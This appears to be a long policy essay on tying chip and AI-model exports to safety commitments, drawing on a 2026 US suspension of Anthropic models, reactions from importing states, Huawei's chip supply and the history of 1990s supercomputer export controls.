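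On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

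A senior administration official gave a different account, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Anthropic later tested a range of other models on the single exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On that evidence, the order denied allies a tool without removing the particular danger.

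On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security risks itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models for testing. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access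 to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

This partly supports the case for conditional access, because the government withheld something valuable and within three weeks had promises on testing and reporting. But those promises came from an American company under the government's direct authority. Foreign users lost the models because of a dispute they were not part of, and no commitment they made would have restored their access. If a state can lose access even when it keeps its safety commitments, it has less reason to make them.

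Reactions abroad were angry. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council declared in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

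The former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Proponents of safety conditions should find this criticism uncomfortable, because Britain has one of the world's most respected public bodies for testing AI models and still lost access to Mythos along with everyone else.

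India sought reassurance but also began to hedge. On 25 June its government said that the United States would not abruptly deny it access to AI, according to a report collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that by early July the IT ministry was building its own capability to test critical software instead of waiting for Anthropic's model. Others wanted to go much further. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a national fund of 500 billion rupees a year (about $5 billion) and calls to embrace open-source and Chinese models. Outlook Business reports that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, preferred to concentrate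 on applications.

Some of this reaction was out of proportion to the damage. Shamir pointed out at the time that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and that freely downloadable models were only months behind. The longer-term effect may matter more. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control could increase American leverage for a while and then encourage allies to depend less on American AI.

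Chip suppliers, though, could at first gain business, because a country that no longer trusts foreign models has to run its own and needs hardware to do so. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Japan would gain control over its models but remain exposed to American decisions about chips.

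### What importing states object to

Many governments have already seen a similar arrangement in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967, and asked all others to renounce such weapons in return for promises of peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Critics have said ever since that it divided the world into haves and have-nots, and India has refused to sign it largely for that reason.

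Conditional access to chips could look worse than nuclear non-proliferation, in which the nuclear powers at least accepted a vague obligation to negotiate away their own advantage. The United States had no federal AI law when Shamir wrote in June 2026, so if it demanded that India or Brazil legally require developers to test their models, it would hold them to a duty it had not imposed on itself. Caps on chips also rank states publicly. An industry source told Winter-Levy that country limits would serve as a "trustometer", showing how much Washington trusted each state. The short-lived Diffusion Rule put western European countries in its top tier and much of eastern Europe in the second, dividing members of the same single market.

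The proponents' designs partly address this complaint. Both O'Keefe and Trager et al. would hold supplier states to the same standards as everyone else, and O'Keefe would add aid. If suppliers kept to those terms, the comparison with the nuclear treaty would be much weaker, but importers have to judge the suppliers they actually deal with.

The terms that chip suppliers offer change often. In 2025 the United States required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the requirement. Chatham House calls American chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says its shifts disrupt planning even in the allied countries that help make the chips. Data centres take years to plan, finance and build, so a government deciding whether to pass a safety law in exchange for chips would want to know that the offer will outlast the next change of policy, and no US official can promise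 that.

Importers also suspect that American security arguments hide commercial aims. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, it put a 25 percent tariff on the chips. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, suggested in 2025 that the government might approve exports more readily if American firms ran the data centres. There are security reasons to prefer an American operator, but the preference also brings business to American firms.

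The State Department's draft letter is the most explicit example, though it concerns diplomatic loyalty more than sales. Reuters reported the letter in August 2026, and Brookings summarises its text. Addressed to 35 countries, it would bar members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, minerals and other AI supplies, from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, one of which, Kazakhstan, had also joined Pax Silica. But the draft never mentions China, and its wording is broad enough to cover an independent project by, say, Japan and Germany. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is better evidence of what some officials wanted than of American policy.

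Chips that report on themselves give a more concrete reason for the same distrust. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. Belfield would go further and consider chips that stop working unless the supplier renews its permission. Such features would make cheating easier to detect, but they would also take away an importer's main protection. The June order disabled Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic controlled access to it, whereas a chip in an Indian data centre keeps running whatever the US government decides, unless it needs the supplier's permission.

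Gomes proposes that chips attest to how they are being used, but he wants an international institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency to govern the system, and he lists civil liberties among the problems to solve. Shared control would address the fear of control by one government, but some importers may still resist inspection. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technological "swing states" use the opacity of AI systems to gain influence between Washington and Beijing. Such states have little reason to welcome chips that reduce that opacity.

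Importers can do more than accept or refuse the conditions. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, pooling efforts with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. Europe, Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory that American companies need. Shamir wants Europe to use that position, and to host more data centres for American developers, so that the United States would lose more by cutting it off. Brookings considers it safer to treat this mutual dependence as a reason for restraint than to use it as a threat. Few buyers in the Global South have anything comparable to withhold.

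### Leicht's doubts about middle powers

In June 2025, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers did not understand how much they would need AI, which is a problem for both sides. The Diffusion Rule threatened India's plans for data centres and divided the EU, yet it drew no meaningful public reaction in the countries affected. The UAE was the exception because it knew what it wanted and negotiated for it.

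Chips would be a poor bargaining tool if importing governments undervalue access to them, because those governments would not make large or lasting concessions to get it, however much the supplier could hurt them by refusing. Leicht compared the supplier's position to selling Nvidia shares in 2015, when buyers existed but few would have paid for the growth to come. He also doubted that any single shock would make these governments recognize the value of access.

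He advised judging middle powers by what they do, though the outcry of June 2026 seems to count against him. On 30 July, seven weeks after the order, the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", backed by at most 10 billion euros of public money. Brookings observes that the public commitment had shrunk over the preceding 18 months. Europe's politicians had plainly become more aware of their dependence, but the budget suggests they were not yet willing to pay much to reduce it.

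Leicht's second doubt is about safety rules themselves. Schwab and colleagues summarise his 2026 argument that campaigners have misjudged what middle powers can achieve. The EU's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. International agreements cannot bind a US government that sees control over domestic AI as a strategic necessity. In his view, the practical option left to middle powers is to govern how people and companies use AI models at home.

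If Leicht is right, a supplier that attaches conditions to chip access could win every concession it asked for and still change little about frontier development, because the developers are elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues set out to test his argument, and their survey of twenty jurisdictions partly supports it. Prohibitions there address what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do. The researchers are more hopeful than Leicht about closing the gaps, and they think governments can close some of them without waiting for an international agreement. A supplier that accepted Leicht's view could still ask for something useful, such as incident reporting in hospitals and banks that run AI on imported chips, though this would be a more modest aim than preventing a global catastrophe.

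Leicht has more recently proposed that allied democracies build frontier models together, which would take some countries out of the bargain. Reed reports that this would cost around $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about what Shamir expects Meta alone to invest in 2026. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj praises Leicht's honesty about the cost but fears that governments will see the cost as a reason to do nothing. Until the coalition has its own chips, it would also remain a very large customer of the suppliers it wants to be independent of.

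### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as whether one country should ever set the terms of another's technology, but a good deal of it is about facts. Proponents of conditions think a supplier's control over chips will last long enough to enforce a bargain, while supporters of diffusion expect the conditions themselves to make that control end sooner.

The proposals assume that supplier governments would use their leverage for safety, but importers see them pursuing tariffs, exclusive alliances and orders for American firms. The conditions in actual licences and agreements are better evidence of suppliers' aims than either side's speeches.

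Supporters of export controls doubt that anyone can check what happens inside a foreign data centre. Proponents of tying chip access to safety commitments are more hopeful, although finding a missing chip is very different from judging whether a regulator does its job. It is also unclear how importing states would respond over ten or twenty years. They might comply fully, comply only on paper, buy from someone else or build their own industry, and the reactions of June 2026 are too recent to show which.

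Pressure from abroad may not be able to produce good safety practice at all. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards under threat, but it already had the engineers, the tests and a working relationship with government evaluators. A ministry without any of these could sign the same commitments and be unable to carry them out.

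## How long suppliers of AI chips can keep their leverage

How long a supplier's leverage lasts depends on what the buyer wants the chips for. In the simple model of compliance, the penalty for breaking a promise grows with V − O, the gap between what a state gets from the supplier and the best it can do elsewhere. That gap is still very wide for a state that wants to train a frontier model, but a state that only wants to run existing models can find substitutes more easily. Adapting a model lies between the two. A developer trains someone else's model a little further, perhaps on legal texts in Malay, using a small fraction of the original compute.

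### What China can supply

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative to American-designed AI chips. Much of the public information about their output comes from Huawei. In September 2026 the company said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built with its 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of processors linked closely enough to work as one machine. If each has 384 processors, like the version Huawei launched in 2025, the total is about 384,000 chips.

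Huawei's Eric Xu also says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Глава Huawei* (2026), although the company admits that Nvidia's Chinese share is hard to measure. American chips remain in that market. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved chips may not all be delivered, but they number more than twice as many as Huawei's supernodes probably contain, and they are generally faster.

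Chinese demand also limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can sell to other countries, such as Malaysia. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting their Nvidia budgets to domestic chips (Free Malaysia Today, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). For the next year or two, US restrictions on China may therefore help protect American leverage over third countries by keeping Huawei's output at home. Over a longer period, they give Huawei the revenue and customers it needs to expand, which would weaken that leverage.

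Huawei has delivered very little of what it has announced abroad. In 2025 it tried to sell roughly 2,000 processors to customers in the Gulf and South-East Asia. It could not make enough of its 910C chips, so it offered a weaker chip, and none of these attempts led to a sale, according to Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. In August 2026 Huawei tried again in Egypt, offering 1,408 of its newer 950-series chips for training and 600 chips for running models. Stan estimates that the whole order is roughly as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors.

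The US State Department answered Huawei's offer by assembling a rival consortium from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. Huawei's offer was tiny, but it seems to have brought Egypt a better American one. A rival supplier's offer can therefore improve a buyer's terms before the rival has shipped anything.

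Malaysia's government may become the first outside China to openly choose Chinese AI processors over American ones. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), which it hopes will give it more control over national data, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). But it had not signed anything, and it was considering the 910C because Huawei was still making the 950 line in limited numbers (Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The Trump administration warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, and no government has yet openly defied that warning.

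Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in the Gulf since 2018. Lee found that much of the work is in surveillance and smart cities, and that the largest contract with a public price is a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime.

A government that wants 100,000 chips would need about fifty times the number Huawei offered Egypt. Huawei's Ascend 960 is expected on the market in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It should narrow the gap in quality with American chips, but quantity is the bigger obstacle for a foreign buyer. A delivery of tens of thousands of Chinese chips to a single middle power would be the first sign that American leverage over large orders was ending.

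### Ways of doing without imported chips

A state that cannot or will not import chips on the supplier's terms has four other routes, and they replace different things.

| Route | Training a frontier model | Adapting a model | Running a model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting compute abroad | Only from a few very large providers | Yes | Yes | Continuing fees, and the host can stop the service at once |
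| Smuggling chips | No | Yes | For a limited number of users | A mark-up, legal risk and no help from the manufacturer |
| Downloading open-weight models | Provides a finished model some months late | Provides the model but no compute | Provides the model but no compute | Nothing for most models, but the state still needs chips to use them |
| A domestic chip industry | After many years, if at all | Eventually | Eventually, and probably first | Tens of billions of dollars |

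Renting is the quickest of these, but a state that rents from an American company mostly trades one form of dependence on the United States for another. Washington has also begun to regulate remote access, with its rule of November 2026. China now offers an alternative. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after the domestic launch. The company says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Those features matter mainly to customers who train or adapt models, since a long run on thousands of chips will almost certainly have hardware faults.

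Earlier that month, a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) data centre intended for foreign customers began operating in a coastal city in southern China, using Ascend 950DT chips (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026). Because the chips stay in China, Huawei doesn't have to export them, but customers would be left without any chips if the service ended. The US order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut off access to a service provided over a network, and Beijing could do the same.

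Smuggling provides far fewer chips. In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At Burga's price of about $25,000 a chip, the shipment held fewer than 500 chips. That is enough for a company to adapt a model or run one for a modest number of users. A government would find it hard to do much more with smuggled chips, because satellites reliably detect data centres big enough for about 10,000 chips, and governments would not normally hide a national AI project.

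The Malaysian case is also evidence of leverage, because Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025 under pressure from Washington and then enforced them. But smuggling can still hurt honest buyers in the region. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia during a US crackdown on Chinese access to them, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). A buyer that loses its supply because of other people's smuggling has more reason to consider Huawei.

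Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the strongest substitute for training one's own. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which safety rules would probably cover.

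A state that downloads an open-weight model skips the most expensive stage of AI development and ends up perhaps half a year behind the leading models. A supplier that demanded safe training practices in exchange for chips could not influence how that model was trained, because its developer trained it elsewhere and has already released it. But the state still needs chips to run the model, and a better free model makes those chips more useful. Open weights therefore weaken a supplier's influence over training while increasing what a buyer would pay for compute. Conditions on deployment, such as a requirement to report serious incidents, would remain more effective.

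The lag could also grow if tighter US controls slow the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, since they still depend partly on Nvidia chips, or if developers stop publishing their weights. A government that relies on open-weight models depends on a few foreign companies continuing to release them, whether out of generosity or for business reasons.

Building a domestic chip industry could in principle replace everything foreign suppliers provide, but it is by far the slowest route. CNAS reports that China is investing close to $100 billion through its national semiconductor fund alone, and Huawei's best chips still trail Nvidia's. No middle power has China's engineers or home market. South Korea and Japan already produce important parts of the supply chain and could perhaps build a processor industry over a decade, but this is hardly an option for Egypt or Brazil.

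### Old chips and cheaper models

The ageing of chips helps suppliers keep their leverage, as Belfield argued, because a state that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new ones. Its old chips still work, but its rivals' newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity.

For any fixed ability, time works for the buyer. The 2024 estimate that CNAS cites has the compute needed to train a model of given ability halving every eight months. Suppose a state owns 1/r of the compute that the largest training runs use today and never buys another chip. It will be able to train a model as good as today's best after

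t = 8 × log₂(r) months.

A state with a tenth of the compute would need about 27 months to match the models of 2026, and a state with a hundredth would need about 53 months. If the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, they would grow about 460-fold over those 53 months. The second state would then be far behind the leaders, but it would still have all the capabilities that worry people in the models of 2026, even if suppliers refused to sell it more chips.

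These figures are rough. Progress in algorithms may slow, and much of it comes from experiments that take a lot of compute. CNAS lists running such experiments and deploying models at scale among the lasting advantages of countries with the most chips. Chatham House gives more weight to efficiency. It points out that developers increasingly improve models by designing them better and running them more efficiently, and that small models for particular tasks become more valuable as more people adopt them. Both can be right, because CNAS is mainly concerned with leading the world in AI and Chatham House with getting useful work done.

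A supplier has the most leverage before the first large shipment. Each delivery permanently adds to what the buyer can do without the supplier, and the chips already delivered become more useful as methods improve. A supplier that wanted lasting influence would deliver in small lots and check compliance between them. Buyers would dislike this because a half-filled data centre earns little, and a rival could attract them by offering to deliver everything at once.

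### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control computing power over a long period before, and the result should worry supporters of conditional access. Cray Research, an American company, introduced the first supercomputers in the mid-1970s. After Japan learned to make them too, the two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. Johnston (1998) judges in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the system worked until the second half of the 1980s. It was difficult to acquire or use a supercomputer in secret because the machines were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years.

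Export officials rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which could be a poor guide to how well a computer did a particular job. In 1992, computers above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. In 1993, the Clinton administration redefined a supercomputer as one with at least 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested that Washington had acted alone, and raised its own threshold only to 1,500.

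In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, civilian buyers could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers and weapons programmes needed one for machines of 2,000 or more. Tier 4 states, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing.

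The limits did not last. The table shows how the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 changed, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). After 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers.

| Date of the change | Limit without an individual licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
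| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000, exactly the new limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary one could exceed the speed at which a Chinese company had needed a licence eight years earlier.

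The 1996 rules drew heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. *Building on the Basics* concluded that American technology of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS was already available worldwide and uncontrollable, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. "Uncontrollable" meant that tracking the machines would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. To judge whether a computer was controllable, Goodman and his colleagues considered its power, its size, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many the manufacturer had sold and through whom, and the price of the basic version. They argued that customers would start replacing a model after it had been on the open market for about two years, and that the manufacturer would then lose track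 of the old machines.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined the study in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO found that Goodman and his colleagues had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had called the cost of control intolerable without calculating it. Their threshold for how many machines would be hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The departments had also asked them to assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes, but they did not, because the government did not collect the data. Officials raised the limits anyway, without analysing the threat. They could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

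A companion GAO audit, *Export Controls* (1998), found that buyers in tier 3 mostly could not get similar machines elsewhere. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, the few Japanese and European competitors had export controls of their own, and American manufacturers reported losing no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals. Russia had probably never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and China's early machines ran at about 2,500. India had earlier bought a Cray under strict American conditions, and its own Param series, which used American microprocessors, had reached about 2,000.

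The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept that made little sense in an open world market. This argument suited a department that promotes exports, but it had some merit. GAO had asked whether anyone else sold comparable machines, while the Stanford researchers had asked whether anyone could keep track of American ones. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency connected the two questions when it told GAO that US exports of computers and parts helped create foreign availability.

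The Stanford researchers had warned that users could add processors to a machine after buying it, or link many cheap computers into a cluster that worked as one. GAO correctly reported in 1998 that it had found no proof that countries of concern had evaded the limits by upgrading American machines. But clusters became common, as the researchers had expected, and in December 2000 GAO itself called the controls "ineffective" in the title of a report. It recommended abandoning MTOPS, and the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies made the same recommendation a few months later.

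### Where AI chips differ

The old controls failed because buyers could cluster parts that needed no licence into a machine that did. AI developers also combine thousands of chips, but those chips are themselves controlled. Ordinary processors are a poor replacement, since a frontier training run would need an enormous number of them and far more electricity. Anyone evading the controls today has to collect tens of thousands of restricted chips, which is much harder than buying office computers.

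The demand for compute has also changed. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), and GAO reported that personal computers were adequate for designing a simple nuclear weapon. Once ordinary computers passed those levels, the controls could no longer keep others from doing that work. Frontier AI keeps needing more compute, so a supplier can hold its lead if it sells only older chips. But a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, takes a certain amount of compute, as the bomb and the fighter did, and that amount falls every year.

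Tracking AI chips may be easier now, even though the world has thousands of times more of them than the Stanford researchers thought anyone could follow. Most belong to a few companies with enormous data centres, which is how Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them. But the two-year problem may return as those companies replace their chips. Millions of older ones could reach the second-hand market, where a middle power could buy enough to run good models without going through a supplier.

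In 1993 computer manufacturers complained that export limits were costing them sales, and an industry association warned that users could build supercomputers from mid-range machines like "a Lego set". President Clinton, who had received significant support from California technology companies, was sympathetic. His administration loosened the controls while American companies still dominated the market, so the United States gave up much of its leverage before any rival could take it away. Nvidia makes similar arguments today, and the US government has approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China, the main target of its controls. A middle power that expects the United States to keep loosening its controls has good reason to refuse demanding safety conditions and wait for an easier offer.

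## What the United States has asked of chip importers since 2025

The United States has changed its terms for chip importers several times since January 2025. The Biden administration published a worldwide rule. The Trump administration dropped it and bargained with Gulf states one at a time, and in November 2026 it tightened access for five other countries. The published terms mostly dealt with where the chips go, who uses them and how well their owners guard them, and none required an importing country to develop AI safely.

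### The Diffusion Rule

BIS had already tried a smaller scheme. From October 2024, the operator of a foreign data centre could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it import chips without a separate licence for each order. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask operators about their customers, security and compliance procedures. The host government also had to assure the US government that any technology it received would be "safe and secure". The questions to operators concerned theft and diversion, and the host government's assurance probably did too, although its wording sounds like a safety commitment.

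The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this approach to whole countries, sorting them into three tiers. Eighteen allies in the top tier, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy American chips almost without limit. Adversaries in the bottom tier could still buy essentially none. The middle tier held nearly everyone else, including India and, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, almost two dozen NATO members.

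The caps on middle-tier countries would have worked through licensing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the bureau would normally have approved license applications until a country reached its allocation of roughly 50,000 chips, and would have refused them after that. Small orders would not have counted toward the allocation.

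A government could double its chip allocation by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) referred to "security and trust standards" for foreign AI industries and called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails". The agreements were supposed to promote shared values about how countries develop and use AI, but in substance they required governments to align their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. These agreements were probably the closest the United States came to offering chips in exchange for promises about AI development, but they did not require anyone to test a model.

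A company from a middle-tier country, such as G42, could become a "national" validated end user by making security commitments that the US government could verify and giving the assurances on human rights. It could then build data centres in specified places, up to a set size, and their chips would not count towards its country's cap.

American companies and those from some allied countries could become "universal" validated end users and build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. A US cloud company with a million chips could therefore have installed 70,000 of them in India, more than India's entire basic allocation,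 without any agreement between the two governments. The easiest way for a middle power to get a large data centre quickly would have been to host an American one, which an American company would still have controlled.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and set security standards for storing them. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. These provisions regulated who could hold a model and how to guard it, but did not address whether it was dangerous to release.

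Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". This helps explain why the rule contained no terms on safe development, because Washington had little reason to ask middle powers how they would train frontier models if most of them were never going to train any.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before its main requirements would have taken effect. Industry and American partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Oracle called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". BIS now argued that it would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by ranking them in the second tier. Biden officials had expected importers to accept the terms because China could not yet export many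 chips. That expectation was never tested, because no country had to decide whether to accept them.

BIS promised a replacement but left the old rule in the regulations for another eighteen months, which confused even specialists. The rule had moved part of the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters to a different section, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, so BIS had to confirm in 2026 that the requirement still applied. Foreign governments had even more trouble finding out what they would have to promise, because there was no longer a general offer to read.

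### Bargains with the Gulf states

The Trump administration announced its agreement with the UAE in the same week that it dropped the Diffusion Rule. The agreement provided for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the rule would have let most countries import through 2027. According to press reports at the time, a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

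According to a White House fact sheet, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on its own territory. This investment is a form of payment and does not make the chips in Abu Dhabi more secure or the models running on them safer. The UAE also accepted a familiar export-control condition by promising to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

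Licences came more slowly than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of the yearly share reported in May. Microsoft said the same month that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE under Biden-era licences, and now had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 dates from 2020 and is many times less powerful than a GB300, so Microsoft's figures represent a much smaller number of physical chips. All of these figures are permissions or company statements, and fewer chips may arrive than a permission allows.

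The UAE is the clearest case of an importer changing its behaviour and receiving a reward, because it moved to a better country group in July 2026. The change began before 2025, when G42 broke with Huawei and other Chinese companies. But the UAE could also offer more investment than most middle powers can, so it is hard to tell how much its behaviour and its investment each contributed to the move.

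Asking for investment also limits how much a supplier can ask for on safety. In the simple model of compliance, a state accepts a supplier's terms only if their total burden is less than V − O, which was 4 in the starting case. If the required investment is a burden of 3, the state will refuse any safety commitments that add more than 1. A Gulf fund that expects a good return on an American data centre may not face this trade-off, but Brazil or Indonesia very likely would.

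### Export packages, an alliance and a draft rule

Elsewhere, the Trump administration mainly wanted to sell more. A July 2025 executive order set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures, and the government helps finance those it selects. Buyers would get models that American companies had already trained and, presumably, tested. A package could therefore improve safety in the buyer's country without any promise from its government, but only while the country kept using those models.

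Officials also considered applying the Gulf approach more widely. In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft rule that might require foreign buyers of 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centres or provide security guarantees. BIS eventually issued the rule in November, and Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes no investment requirement.

Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, offers its members cooperation and investment but no published allocation of chips. Singapore was among the first to join, in December 2025. Eleven months later, BIS singled it out, along with four other countries, for new licence requirements, so membership evidently did not guarantee easy access to chips.

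### The rule of November 2026

The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region. At Burga's price of $25,000 a chip, that would be about 300,000 chips, or fewer if they included newer models, which cost more. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

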